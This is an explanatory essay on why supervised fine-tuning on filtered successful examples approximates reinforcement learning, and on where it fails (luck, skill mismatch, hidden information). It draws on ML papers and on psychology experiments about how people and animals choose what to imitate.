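*Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning* (Qin and Springenberg, 2025) gives a small example with two levers. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right lever always does. If someone pulls each lever 50 times, 25 of the left pulls and all 50 of the right pulls succeed. A student that clones these 75 successes pulls left a third of the time and gets an average reward of 5/6. This is better than the average of 3/4 in the unfiltered data but worse than the 1 it would get by always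 pulling right. Filtering removed the 25 failed left pulls, which were the evidence against that lever.

In a task with one step, the gain has a simple formula. The student's new success rate is the average of $q^2$ divided by the average of $q$, so

$$\text{new rate} - \text{old rate} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_\beta(q)}{\mathbb{E}_\beta[q]}.$$

For the levers this is 0.0625/0.75, or about 0.083. A variance is never negative, so with unlimited data the filter cannot hurt. It helps most when some actions succeed much more often than others. The formula assumes that each action succeeds as often for the student as it did for the data source.

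The student can also repeat the process on its own new attempts. Each round doubles the odds that it picks the right lever, to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1, and the average payoff rises to 0.83, 0.90 and 0.94.

In a longer task, the same multiplication happens at every step. In a written solution, each token's probability is multiplied by the chance of success just after the token divided by the chance just before it. When these factors are multiplied together, the intermediate chances cancel, and every wrong answer ends up with probability zero. If the checker always marks the same answer the same way, a student that copied the successes perfectly would solve every question in the data but could still fail on new ones.

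Training a model to make recorded failures less likely can ruin the model, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit and training can keep lowering the probability of a failure indefinitely. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) describes removing the failures as a simple way to avoid this. However, the model then stays close to the data source and can make only limited progress before it needs fresh attempts.

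### Filtered cloning as a bound on the reinforcement learning objective

Qin and Springenberg use an inequality from older work on reinforcement learning to connect filtered cloning with the student's success rate. The first step writes that success rate as an average over recorded trajectories:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \beta}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\beta(\tau)}\, R(\tau)\right].$$

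The ratio corrects for the difference between the data source and the student. A trajectory that the student would produce twice as often as the data source does counts double. This requires the data source to have some chance of producing any trajectory the student might produce.

The second step replaces the ratio $u$ with $1 + \log u$, which is never larger than $u$. Collecting the terms that do not depend on the student gives

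$$J(\theta) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \beta}\big[R(\tau)\,\log \pi_\theta(\tau)\big] + \text{constant}.$$

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, the average on the right is the student's mean log-probability of the successful trajectories, multiplied by the share of trajectories that succeeded. Supervised fine-tuning on filtered data maximises this quantity, which raises a lower bound on the student's success rate.

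How close the bound is depends on the ratio:

| Student's probability ÷ source's probability | Value in the bound |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | −3.61 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.69 |
| 10 | 3.30 |

The two columns are equal only when the ratio is 1. A ratio near 0 means that the student has nearly stopped producing something that once worked. This reduces the true payoff little if the student has a better route to success, but the bound falls without limit as the ratio approaches 0. This is why a student trained by cloning keeps pulling the left lever. At the start, the true payoff and the bound are both 0.75. Cloning the successes raises the bound to its maximum of 0.79 and the true payoff to 0.83. If the student always pulled right, it would earn 1, but the bound would be minus infinity.

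*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) states the bound without its constant. That version holds for any language model, because a success rate is at least zero and the logarithm of a probability is at most zero. The constant is needed to make the two sides equal when the student and the data source are the same.

That point of equality makes the bound useful. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) notes that a policy which improves on the data source according to the bound must also improve the true objective. A student that starts from a different policy has no such guarantee. Suppose the student already pulls the right lever 90% of the time and earns 0.95. Cloning the same 75 successes raises the bound but lowers the student's payoff to 0.83. A language model that trains on another model's solutions also starts from a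 different policy than the data source, so the bound alone does not show that its success rate will rise.

### Importance weights and long trajectories

The ratio $\pi_\theta(\tau)/\beta(\tau)$ is called an *importance weight*. Qin and Springenberg propose keeping an approximation of it in the training loss, so that recorded successes count more if the student is now likely to produce them. In the lever example, this has the same effect as collecting fresh attempts from the student and filtering them again. The share of right pulls keeps growing until the student never pulls left.

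A trajectory's weight is the product of the ratios at all its steps. If the student gives each token 0.9 times the probability that the data source gave it, the weight after 100 tokens is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. If the ratio is 1.1 instead, the weight is about 14,000. These two weights differ by a factor of about 500 million, so a few trajectories may determine the whole update. A difference of only 1% per token has a similar effect after 1,000 tokens.

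In practice, Qin and Springenberg limit the weights, which brings the method back towards ordinary cloning. A more basic problem in their main language experiment was that they did not have the probabilities of the teacher model that wrote the 1,000 training solutions, so they used those of the student's starting version in the denominator. Their weights therefore reflect how far the student has moved during training and do not correct for the difference between the student and the teacher.

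The method still did well in that experiment. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, a 32-billion-parameter model trained with it scored 66.7%, against 56.7% for ordinary cloning of the same solutions, a difference of three problems. On MATH-500, a larger set of maths problems, the scores were almost equal, at 94.8% and 94.4%. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that the weighted method raised another model's AIME 2024 score from 11.3% to 17.6% but cut its score on an instruction-following test from 73.9% to 43.9%.

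*On the Generalization of SFT* proposes Dynamic Fine-Tuning, which multiplies the loss on expert behaviour by the student's own probability of that behaviour. This cancels the very large weights that cloning puts on unlikely actions. Zhu and colleagues prove that the method gives a tighter bound than cloning, but they also identify a feedback loop. Demonstrations that already have high probability under the student get more weight, which raises their probability further, so training concentrates on fewer and fewer of them.

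In their experiments, the method worked well for maths and badly for medicine. With 10,000 maths solutions, it raised a model's average score from 12.6% to 27.8%, while cloning reached 16.7%. With 10,000 medical questions, it lowered another model's score from 31.4% to 29.2%, while cloning raised it to 33.4%. One plausible reason is that the student model assigns low probability to medical facts it has not yet learned, so the weighting suppresses the facts it needs to learn. Zhu and colleagues added a penalty for moving away from the original model, and this version reached 28.8% in maths and 42.0% in medicine.

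### When recorded data support more than copying

An outcome filter uses rewards only to decide which trajectories to keep. *Offline reinforcement learning* (RL), which also needs no new attempts, uses rewards to estimate the expected return from each recorded action if the learner makes the later choices. It then prefers the actions with the highest estimates. This lets it learn from the good parts of failed trajectories. If one drive goes well until the city centre and another goes well only from there on, offline RL can combine the good parts, while an outcome filter would discard both drives.

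Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared the two approaches mathematically. They assumed that the total return is at most 1. They also assumed that the data include everything the best policy does, though perhaps too rarely. The number $C^*$ measures how rarely: it is the largest ratio between how often the best policy takes some action in some situation and how often the data contain it. Data from the best policy itself have $C^* = 1$. With $|S|$ possible situations, a horizon of $H$ steps and $N$ recorded steps, the gap to the best policy is at most about

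$$\text{cloning:}\;\; \frac{(C^*-1)H}{2} + \frac{|S|H}{N}, \qquad \text{offline RL:}\;\; \sqrt{\frac{C^*|S|H}{N}} + \frac{C^*|S|H}{N},$$

ignoring constants and logarithms. The offline RL here is a conservative kind that lowers its estimate for any action with few recorded examples.

The first term of the bound for cloning does not shrink as the data grow. With $C^* = 1.001$, any amount of data leaves a bound that allows a loss of at least 0.05 with 100 steps and 0.5 with 1,000 steps. The gap for offline RL shrinks to zero as the data grow, although halving it can take four times as much data.

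Filtering out whole trajectories that are poor attempts may lower the first term of the cloning bound by bringing $C^*$ closer to 1, but keeping only a fraction $\alpha$ of the data multiplies the second term by $1/\alpha$. If the data come from a perfect expert, there are no poor attempts to remove, so filtering can only make the bound worse.

In Qin and Springenberg's control experiments, training on only selected examples helped in one task and hurt in another. For a simulated hopping robot, the recordings came from all stages of a training run, and cloning the best tenth raised the score from 18 to 76, where 100 is roughly expert level. A good offline RL method reached 95, so filtering had not extracted everything useful from the data. In a simulated kitchen, cloning a full set of successful demonstrations gave 62.5% success, but cloning from scratch on a selected 5% gave only 28.9%.

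Kumar and colleagues prove that, given data from a perfect expert and no further assumptions, no method limited to recordings can beat cloning in the worst case. Offline RL can do better if only a few situations are critical. For example, a robot in a wide corridor can head in many directions and still reach the door, but it has to be precise at the door. Offline RL can learn from rewards that most directions in the corridor are good enough, whereas cloning tries to reproduce the expert's exact choices there. The proof of this advantage covers a simplified case in which the data contain every action in every situation and a trajectory includes about one critical step on average.

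The advantage can be larger with imperfect data. Attempts by a noisy expert include mistakes and their consequences, which a perfect expert never shows. If they also cover the best policy's situations well enough, the guarantee for offline RL worsens with the square root of the horizon, while the one for cloning an equal amount of expert data worsens in proportion to the horizon. Kumar and colleagues tested this on three simulated grasping tasks:

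| Task | Cloning, expert data | Offline RL, expert data | Offline RL, noisy data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open, grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| Close, open, grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| Pick, place, open, grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

Agents learned far more from worse behaviour with rewards attached than from the same amount of expert behaviour alone. Offline RL with noisy data also beat behavioural cloning with expert data on seven Atari games.

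In other tests, cloning did best in a small grid world when the data came from the best policy and the starting positions matched. It also did better at opening a door with a simulated hand using human demonstrations (86.3% against 79.1%). Before careful tuning, offline RL was often no better than cloning and sometimes much worse. The main experiments compare offline RL with plain cloning and with a method that improves on the data source only once, so the case against filtered cloning is mostly theoretical.

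### Success by luck

An action can pass a filter because it was a good choice or because its outcome was lucky. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) illustrates the problem with a choice between three actions. The first always earns 1. The second earns 1 half the time, but its losses are so large that it averages −2.5. The third is a worse gamble that never earns exactly 1.

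Suppose that the data come from someone who picks the actions equally often, and that the filter keeps every attempt that earned 1. The sure action passes every time and the second action passes half the time. A third of the kept attempts are therefore lucky gambles, and a student that clones them earns

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\times(-2.5) + \tfrac{2}{3}\times 1 \approx -0.17$$

on average, although it could have had 1 every time. More data would not change this. The filter did improve on the data source, which averaged about −2.17, but the student still loses money by copying attempts that all made money.

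The same problem affects methods that keep all the data, label each trajectory with its return and request a high return from the trained policy. Decision Transformer, a well-known example, learns which actions usually preceded the requested return. Requesting a return of 1 amounts to cloning the attempts that received a return of 1.

Paster and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and a student that fits them perfectly, the student will consistently achieve the requested outcome if and only if selecting for that outcome doesn't change how the world responds. Given what has happened so far, each next situation must be as likely among the selected trajectories as among all of them. The gamble violates this condition because it always wins in the selected attempts. No policy could win every time in the real world, so those attempts are not a record of competent behaviour.

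The remedy, called ESPER, labels trajectories by the average return of similar behaviour. It works in three phases:

1. A neural network sorts the trajectories into groups. Training rewards it if the group helps to predict the learner's actions and penalises it if the group helps to predict how the world responds. The groups should therefore reflect what the learner did and carry no information about luck.
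2. A second network estimates the average return in each group.
3. The policy learns to predict actions from the situation and this average.

In the gambling example, every attempt at the second action gets the label −2.5, including the ones that earned 1. A request for 1 then leads only to the sure action.

ESPER scored the full 1.0 in the gambling task, while Decision Transformer scored −0.02. In a simplified version of the puzzle game 2048, where new tiles appear at random, ESPER succeeded in 81% of games and Decision Transformer in 57%. Decision Transformer did no better with all five million steps of the 2048 data than with 5% of them. The offline RL method that Kumar and colleagues used also solved the gambling task, because it averages over good and bad outcomes, and it succeeded in 70% of the 2048 games. ESPER needs to learn a decent model of how the world responds, and its first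 phase can be sensitive to training settings.

Luck of this kind can affect the training of language models even when the checker is perfectly consistent. A random guess on a four-option multiple-choice question passes an outcome filter a quarter of the time. A student model trained to imitate the lucky guesses may memorise those answers, but it can carry over only the habit of guessing to new questions.

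The economist Karl Schlag studied a related problem in *Why Imitate, and If So, How?* (1998). Each person in a population repeatedly chooses an action, sees what one other person did and earned, and decides whether to switch. Under Schlag's *proportional imitation rule*, a person never copies someone who earned less, and copies someone who earned more with a probability proportional to the difference.

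To see why the proportion matters, suppose that a safe action always earns 2, while a risky one earns 3 with a probability of 60% and nothing otherwise, for an average of 1.8. If people copy anyone who did better, a safe player who observes a risky one switches 60% of the time, while a risky player who observes a safe one switches 40% of the time, so the population drifts towards the worse action. Under the proportional rule, a player who observes a better result switches with a probability equal to the payoff difference divided by 3, the largest possible difference. The chances become 0.6 × 1/3 = 20% and 0.4 × 2/3 = 27%, and the population drifts towards the safe action. The net flow equals the difference between the average payoffs divided by 3, so it favours the action with the higher average. An outcome filter lacks this property because it ignores how badly the failures went.

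Stricter filters can make the problem of luck worse. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) reviews a 2012 model by Denrell and Liu in which performance depends on merit and on a process that magnifies early luck, such as word of mouth. In this model, merit varies less between people than the strength of the process does, so the very best results tend to come from people whose luck was magnified most, and the people just below the top have the highest expected merit.

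Liu and Tsay illustrate this with 8,297 acts in the US music charts between 1980 and 2008. An act that reached the top 20 could expect its next single to reach only between 40 and 45. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the best predicted next single.

Differences in reliability can have the same effect. For example, a group might contain 90 steady performers whose scores average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, and 10 erratic ones whose scores average 0 with a standard deviation of 3. About 96% of the scores between 1 and 2 would come from the steady performers, but 88% of the scores above 4 would come from the erratic ones, so a filter that keeps only the highest scores would mostly select the weaker performers. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens also show, in *When More Selection is Worse*, that repeated selection can first raise and then lower the average skill of the survivors, even in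 a simple model where performance is skill plus noise.

### Success by skill that the learner lacks

Averaging over many attempts removes luck but still leaves the question of whose attempts they were. Suppose that a bold move succeeds 90% of the time for an expert and 20% of the time for a learner, while a safe move succeeds 70% of the time for both. The expert plays the bold move 80% of the time and succeeds in 86% of attempts overall. For the learner, the results of different kinds of copying are:

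| What the learner copies | Share of bold moves | Learner's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| All the expert's attempts | 80% | 30% |
| Only the expert's successes | 84% | 28% |
| Its own successes, one round | 22% | 59% |
| Its own successes, two rounds | 8% | 66% |
| Its own successes, three rounds | 2% | 69% |

The last three rows assume that the learner begins by playing both moves equally often. With more rounds, its success rate approaches 70%.

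Filtering the expert's attempts makes the learner slightly worse. The bold move is better for the expert, so it passes the filter more often and its share of the data grows. The effect is not due to luck and would remain with unlimited data. The learner copies the expert's choices perfectly, so the recorded choices are realizable, but it cannot copy the expert's execution.

The formula for the gain from filtering now needs two success rates for each action, $q_\beta$ for the data source and $q_L$ for the learner:

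$$\text{learner's rate after filtering} - \text{rate after plain cloning} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_\beta(q_\beta, q_L)}{\mathbb{E}_\beta[q_\beta]}.$$

The covariance is positive if the actions that work better for the expert also tend to work better for the learner. This is probably true for many skills. An expert's typing errors or wrong turns would hurt anyone, so removing them helps the learner too. In the example, the covariance is −0.016, which gives a loss of about two percentage points. When learners filter their own attempts, the two success rates are the same, so the covariance becomes a variance, which can't be negative.

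In *Life lessons from reinforcement learning*, the AI researcher Jason Wei describes experts whose methods depend on their own strengths. A footballer keeps possession through physical strength, and an imitator without that strength loses the ball. A researcher's risky experiments work because that researcher wrote the underlying code. Wei advises beginning with imitation, as people do at school, and switching to one's own attempts once they are reasonably good, because someone who only imitates will not surpass a teacher who plays to different strengths. The essay relies on analogy and personal experience, but the arithmetic above supports the same order. A learner that starts by copying all the expert's moves succeeds 30% of the time, and filtering its own attempts raises this to 43%, 58% and 66% over three rounds.

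Filtering can recover the safe move only if the learner sometimes tries it. If the expert had always played the bold move, a learner that copied the expert perfectly would never try the safe one. The example also assumes that the learner never gets better at the bold move. A real beginner might succeed with it 90% of the time after practice, but filtering early attempts would nearly eliminate the move before that happened.

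In written solutions, a token has the same effect whoever writes it, so strong and weak models differ in how well they continue from it. A strong model may open with a substitution because it can carry out the algebra that follows. A weak student can learn the same opening, but on a new problem it then has to finish the algebra itself. In the Bayes formula, $q_\beta$ is the chance of success if the strong model continues.

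Offline RL can correct for some of this. It estimates an action's value on the assumption that the learner makes the later choices, so it can identify an opening as poor for the learner if the data include what happens after weak follow-ups. It can't correct for differences in strength or speed, because it assumes that the recorded action would have had the same effect if the learner had taken it.

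On-policy distillation doesn't automatically solve the problem either. In the bold-move example, an expert that scores the learner's moves by how likely it would be to play them itself will push the learner towards playing bold 80% of the time, and so towards a 30% success rate. The guarantee from Zhang and colleagues doesn't apply here because it requires the expert's scores to track the learner's reward, and in this example they don't.

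An experiment in *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* is consistent with this account but does not prove it. Cloning 10,000 cleaned maths solutions from a 235-billion-parameter model lowered a 1.7-billion-parameter student's score on MATH-500 from 56.4% to 52.2%. When questions the student could already solve were given less weight, its score rose to 57.4% instead. But cloning slightly improved a smaller student, from 22.0% to 24.2%, which is hard to explain by a lack of skill alone. The weighting depends only on how often the student solves the question, so it does not distinguish solutions within the student's reach from those beyond it.

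*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* presents PEAR, a method that gives more weight to the steps of an example solution that the model is likely to take when it later works alone. On logic puzzles and maths problems, models trained this way performed better after a further stage of reinforcement learning. Models that performed better right after training on the examples sometimes performed worse after that stage.

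An expert may also succeed because of information that the learner doesn't have. An expert courier, for example, must cross a river by one of two bridges, and each day one of them is closed. The courier hears on the radio which bridge is open and always arrives on time. The recordings show the courier's route but not the radio message, so a learner that imitates them picks a bridge at random and is late half the time. An outcome filter removes nothing, since every recorded trip was a success. A ferry that arrives on time on 70% of days would suit the learner better, but it isn't in the recordings because the courier never had a reason to take it.

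In every recording where the courier took the north bridge, that bridge was open. A policy that predicts what comes next from its own past actions can therefore treat its choice of the north bridge as evidence that the bridge is open, and drive past a warning sign. Paster and colleagues cite earlier work by Ortega and others that describes such errors as delusions. Training on the learner's own trips would correct this error, because they would include north-bridge trips that ended at a barrier.

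## Experiments with people and animals: how learners choose what to copy

Someone who learns the courier's job by riding along can hear the radio or ask why today's route goes north, which someone with only a recording of the route can't do. People who watch a demonstrator can usually guess the demonstrator's goal, see how the attempt turned out, remember how reliable the demonstrator has been, and judge what they can do themselves. Behaviour cloning ignores all four kinds of information. Psychologists have varied each of them in experiments to see whether people then copy differently.

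### Goals, results and circumstances

In *Understanding the Intentions of Others* (1995), the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff tested whether toddlers copy an adult's movements or the adult's intention. Some 18-month-olds watched an adult complete a simple task with each of five toys, such as pulling a small dumbbell apart. Others watched the adult try and fail, for instance because a hand slipped off the end. Both groups then completed about four of the five tasks, compared with about one for children who had seen neither. If the second group had copied the failed attempts exactly, they would have learned to let go of the dumbbell, and a filter that kept only successful attempts would have discarded what they watched.

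Observers can also reproduce a result without copying every action that led to it. Psychologists call this *emulation*, as distinct from *imitation*. In *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching in Chimpanzees and Children*, Victoria Horner and Andrew Whiten (2005) showed young chimpanzees how to get food out of a box with a stick. The demonstrator first poked the stick into a hole in the top, which had no effect, and then into a hole at the front to reach the food. The chimpanzees tended to copy both steps when the box was opaque, but mostly skipped the first when the box was transparent and they could see a barrier between the top hole and the food. The demonstration's success alone would not have shown them which step was unnecessary.

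An action can also make sense for the demonstrator but not for the observer. In *Rational Imitation in Preverbal Infants* (2002), György Gergely, Harold Bekkering and Ildikó Király tested whether infants notice this. Fourteen-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with the forehead. Some saw an adult whose hands were busy holding a blanket around the shoulders, while others saw an adult whose hands lay free on the table. A week later, 69% of the infants who had seen free hands used their own foreheads, compared with 21% of those who had seen busy hands. Gergely and colleagues concluded that the infants had worked out why the adult used the head. If the adult's hands were busy, the infants had no need to copy the action because their own hands were free. If the adult could have used a hand, the adult may have had a good reason to use the head instead. The experiment was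 small, with 27 infants in the two groups.

Other researchers found the same pattern with different tasks but disagreed about its cause. In *Rational Imitation in 12-Month-Old Infants* (2006), Schwier and colleagues had an adult put a toy dog into its house through the chimney. Infants copied this more often when the door had been open than when it had been locked. Paulus and colleagues proposed a simpler explanation of the lamp experiment in *Imitation in Infancy* (2011). Infants lean on their hands when they bend forward, so they can more easily match the movement of an adult whose hands are on the table than that of an adult wrapped in a blanket. Across several versions of the demonstration, infants copied the action if they could match it to a movement of their own. Beisert and colleagues suspected that the blanket distracted the infants. In *Rethinking "Rational Imitation" in 14-Month-Old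 Infants* (2012), they changed which parts of the scene stood out and got the opposite of the original result.

The evidence that the infants copy selectively is therefore stronger than the evidence for why they do so. If Paulus and colleagues are right, the infants still select what to copy, but they do so based on which actions they can perform, not on an understanding of the adult's reasons.

### Choosing whom to copy

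When observers can't tell whether an answer is right, they can go by the demonstrator's past accuracy. In *Preschoolers Monitor the Relative Accuracy of Informants* (Pasquini, Corriveau and colleagues, 2007), children watched two adults name familiar objects, with one adult making more mistakes than the other. The adults then gave different names to an object the child had never seen, and the child decided whom to believe. Four-year-olds favoured the more accurate adult even when that adult had been right three times out of four and the other once. Three-year-olds did so only when one of the adults had made no mistakes.

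Learners can use a person's track record to decide whether to copy them, even on questions whose answers nobody has checked, and adults rely on it heavily. In *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task*, Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) ran a quiz for 269 people in groups of up to ten. Each of the 100 questions had two possible answers, and players could either answer for themselves or copy someone who had. Nobody found out during the quiz whether a particular answer was right. In the groups that could see the scores of the people they might copy, players who decided to copy picked the highest scorer available 94.3% of the time.

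Later in the quiz, some of these groups could no longer see the scores but could see how often others had copied each player, and they used that number instead. In other groups, the early copiers had seen only random player numbers, so how often a player was copied did not indicate how well they had scored. There was no strong evidence that people in those groups preferred to use it over the random numbers.

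Choosing the right person to copy made little difference to the average score. Players with useful information about others scored 69.7% and 69.5% in the two versions of the quiz, against 66.9% for players without it, a difference too small to be reliable. One reason is that people seldom copied, even with useful information: they did so on at most about 15% of the later questions, and 68 of the 225 people who finished never copied at all. Within the groups that had useful information, people who copied more scored higher. The three best players all happened to be in groups without useful information, so almost nobody copied them.

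People can also be swayed by an undeserved reputation. In *Effects of described demonstrator ability on brain and behavior when learning from others*, Selbing, Becker and colleagues (2025) asked 45 people to choose between two options while trying to avoid electric shocks. Participants first watched demonstrators make the same kind of choice and saw whether each one received a shock. The researchers described some demonstrators as "Best" and others as "Worst", although all of them chose at random. Participants rated the "Best" demonstrators as better performers and were more likely to copy their choices.

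The result needs some caution. Selbing and colleagues had predicted that people would perform better after watching the "Best" demonstrators, but they did not. The difference in copying came from an analysis the researchers added afterwards. Still, it suggests that a label can influence people even when they can see the results for themselves.

### Learning when to copy

Unlike a quiz answer, a technique may work for one person and not for another, so observers need some sense of their own abilities when deciding whether to copy it. In *Prior Experiences and Perceived Efficacy Influence 3-Year-Olds' Imitation* (2008), Williamson, Meltzoff and Markman let children try a task, such as opening a drawer, before an adult showed them a particular technique. The task was easy for some children, but the experimenters had secretly made it difficult for others. The children who had struggled were more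 likely to adopt the adult's technique. A child who struggles has a reason to look for help, but can't know before trying the adult's technique whether they can carry it out.

*Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies* (Schultner, Molleman and Lindström, 2025) came closer to testing what people do when others' success is a bad guide. Earlier researchers had described at least 26 strategies for learning from others, such as copying the majority or successful people, and had often treated them as fixed rules. Schultner and colleagues propose that people learn many of these strategies from their own rewards, by the same process by which they learn which foods taste good.

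In their model, a person judges an action by adding up its features, some of which concern other people. For a hunter deciding whether to go after rabbit or deer,

$$Q(\text{rabbit}) = s_{\text{rabbit}}\,w_{\text{rabbit}} + s_{\text{others}}\,w_{\text{others}}.$$

Here $Q$ is the reward the hunter expects, $s_{\text{rabbit}}$ might be the size of the rabbit, and $s_{\text{others}}$ is the share of other people who hunt rabbit. The weights $w$ reflect how well each feature has predicted the hunter's own rewards. If following the crowd brings high rewards, $w_{\text{others}}$ rises, and if it keeps leading to disappointing ones, the weight falls and can become negative. The same weight applies to other choices, so a hunter who has done well by following the crowd will also tend to follow it when picking mushrooms.

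Six experiments with 1,941 people tested the model. In the first, participants chose repeatedly between two coloured squares while seeing what others had chosen. The majority favoured the square that paid better for one group and the worse one for the other group. Both groups then chose between two new colours that paid equally well. On the first of these choices, 92% of the first group followed the majority, compared with 30% of the second group.

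In the second experiment, participants saw other people's earnings instead of their choices. The option that paid others well also paid participants well in one group, but paid them badly in the other. By the paper's regression estimates, about 97% of the first group picked the option that paid others well when new colours appeared, compared with about 34% of the second. The second group resembled the learner for whom the expert's bold move usually fails. Its members needed their own results to learn to avoid what worked for others.

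In the remaining experiments, participants who could see both what others chose and what they earned relied more on whichever had predicted their own rewards. The habit also carried over to a different task, in which people estimated the number of items on a screen and could then revise their answer after seeing someone else's. The median score for how much people revised was 0.36 among those who had benefited from following the majority and 0.27 among those who had lost by it.

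The last experiment tested for signs that a single process handles both kinds of feature. Participants learned less about a colour when other people's choices also predicted the reward, as they would if the two features shared credit for the reward. In all six experiments, the model fitted people's choices better than fixed rules did. In simulations, it also produced familiar strategies, such as copying the majority, successful people or older people, without any built-in preference for them.

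Coloured squares are much simpler than a craft or a sport, where a beginner can't always tell whether a failure came from the technique or from poor execution. Even so, the experiments suggest that adults can usually judge what to copy because they have had years of feedback on which people and kinds of behaviour were worth following. A network trained by behaviour cloning has had no such feedback, and the standard loss gives it no way to use any.

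### What demonstrators leave out

Copying can be beneficial even when the copier uses no judgement. Luke Rendell and colleagues (2010) found this in a computer tournament, described in *Why Copy Others?* They offered €10,000 for the best strategy for combining learning from others with learning alone, and received 104 entries. The simulated world had 100 possible behaviours. A few had high payoffs and most had low ones, and the payoffs changed over time. In each round, an individual could discover a new behaviour at random, observe what someone else was doing, or perform a behaviour it already knew and collect the payoff. Individuals with higher payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their strategy.

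The winning entry, discountmachine, learned almost entirely by observing others and gave less weight to older information. Most theories at the time had predicted that a mixture of observation and individual learning would do best. Strategies that relied heavily on observation did well even though observing could introduce errors and took as long as discovering something new.

Rendell and colleagues' explanation is that individuals usually performed the best behaviour they knew. A simplified calculation shows how much this helps. Suppose that payoffs follow an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Someone who discovers a behaviour at random gets an average payoff of 1 from it. Someone who knows five behaviours and performs the best of them gets

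$$1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{5} \approx 2.28$$

on average, and anyone who copies that behaviour gets the same payoff after a single observation. If demonstrators chose at random among the behaviours they knew, the copier would get an average of 1 and might as well have experimented alone.

Expert demonstrations have a similar advantage before any engineer filters them, because experts have usually given up the methods that failed for them. In the tournament, however, a behaviour brought the same reward whoever performed it, so what was best for the demonstrator was also good for the copier. A rally driver's best line through a bend isn't good for a beginner, and because the driver shows only that line, the beginner never sees the slow, safe one.

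The demonstrators must also know something worth copying. In *Representational capacity shapes both the "whether" and "how" of social learning*, Taylor-Davies (2026) simulated foragers that had to learn which mushrooms were safe to eat. Each species had yes-or-no features, such as spots or a red cap, and a hidden rule about some of these features determined which species were poisonous. A forager's capacity was the average number of features it could take in at each encounter. Some foragers learned only by eating mushrooms, while others could also learn from the foragers around them.

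All the foragers in a population had the same capacity, so reducing it made learning alone harder and help more valuable, but it also meant that the foragers they might learn from knew less. Learning from others was most useful at intermediate capacity, because there was little worth copying when capacity was very low, and foragers could manage alone when it was high.

How foragers learned from each other also mattered. Some copied another forager's decision to eat or discard a mushroom, while others used the other forager's opinion to revise their own beliefs about the rule. In simple environments with low capacity, revising beliefs could shorten a forager's life, because a wrong belief affected later decisions, whereas a wrongly copied action did harm only once.

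Capacity also changed whom it was best to copy. Taylor-Davies let strategies compete over 10,000 steps in an environment with four features. At low capacity, copying the fittest forager did better than following the majority, because a few foragers had happened to learn more than the rest and were visibly healthier. At high capacity, following the majority did better, because most foragers were right more often than not and their individual mistakes cancelled out.

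The results come only from simulations, and they don't cover a limited learner with a far more capable teacher, whose demonstrations would stay accurate however weak the learner was. Taylor-Davies also assumed that foragers could copy any action perfectly, so the simulations leave out the difficulty a weak student has copying a strong teacher's methods.

### Useless steps and lucky successes

Horner and Whiten also gave their boxes to children aged three and four. Unlike the chimpanzees, the children tended to copy the useless step even when the box was transparent and they could see that the step did nothing. Psychologists call this *overimitation*.

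In *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation* (2007), Derek Lyons, Andrew Young and Frank Keil tried to stop children from copying unnecessary steps. They first trained children between three and five to point out the unnecessary steps in an adult's actions, and praised them for correct answers. The children then watched an adult open new puzzle boxes using both necessary and unnecessary steps. They still copied many of the unnecessary ones, even after the experimenters had told them to avoid anything silly. Lyons and colleagues concluded that children automatically treat an adult's deliberate actions as part of how an object works.

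Another explanation is that children see the extra step as part of the proper way to do things. In *Over-Imitating Preschoolers Believe Unnecessary Actions Are Normative* (2012), Ben Kenward found that many children protested when a puppet left out an unnecessary step. A child learning table manners or a religious ceremony would be right to copy steps that have no physical effect, because the aim is to perform them correctly.

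Copying steps that look useless can also be sensible when their purpose is hard to see. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich gives the example of bitter manioc, a root containing compounds that release cyanide. People in the Colombian Amazon take several days to prepare it. Boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness, so a cook who tried shorter recipes might conclude that the other steps were unnecessary, and the family would suffer from slow poisoning years later.

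The argument comes down to a comparison of costs. If a step takes effort worth $c$, leaving it out when it matters costs $L$, and the chance that it matters is $p$, then copying it is worthwhile whenever

$$p\,L > c.$$

If leaving out a step that matters would do 100 times as much harm as the effort of doing it, copying the step is worthwhile as long as there is more than a 1% chance that it matters. A child who knows little about boxes, or about manioc, can reasonably put the chance higher than that. The reasoning is weaker for a transparent box with a visible barrier, where the child has good evidence that the step does nothing. The same reasoning supports keeping a competent demonstrator's odd steps in training data until there is evidence about what they do.

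Luck causes a different problem, because a good outcome can make a poor method look effective. Chen, Jeong and Rigolizzo (2026), in *Learning in a noisy world*, suspect that people are worse at recognising a lucky success than an unlucky failure. In one of their pilot studies, 412 people read the same message from a buyer who wanted a 20% discount. Half learned that it had worked and half that it had not. Those who learned that it had worked rated it as more informative about how to negotiate (3.46 against 2.71 on a five-point scale) and felt more certain that they knew why it had succeeded than the others did about why it had failed.

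In the other pilot, 200 people estimated how often good strategies fail and how often poor ones succeed. Their estimates averaged 33% and 32%, respectively. But 45% of participants thought unlucky failures were more common than lucky successes, while 36% thought the opposite.

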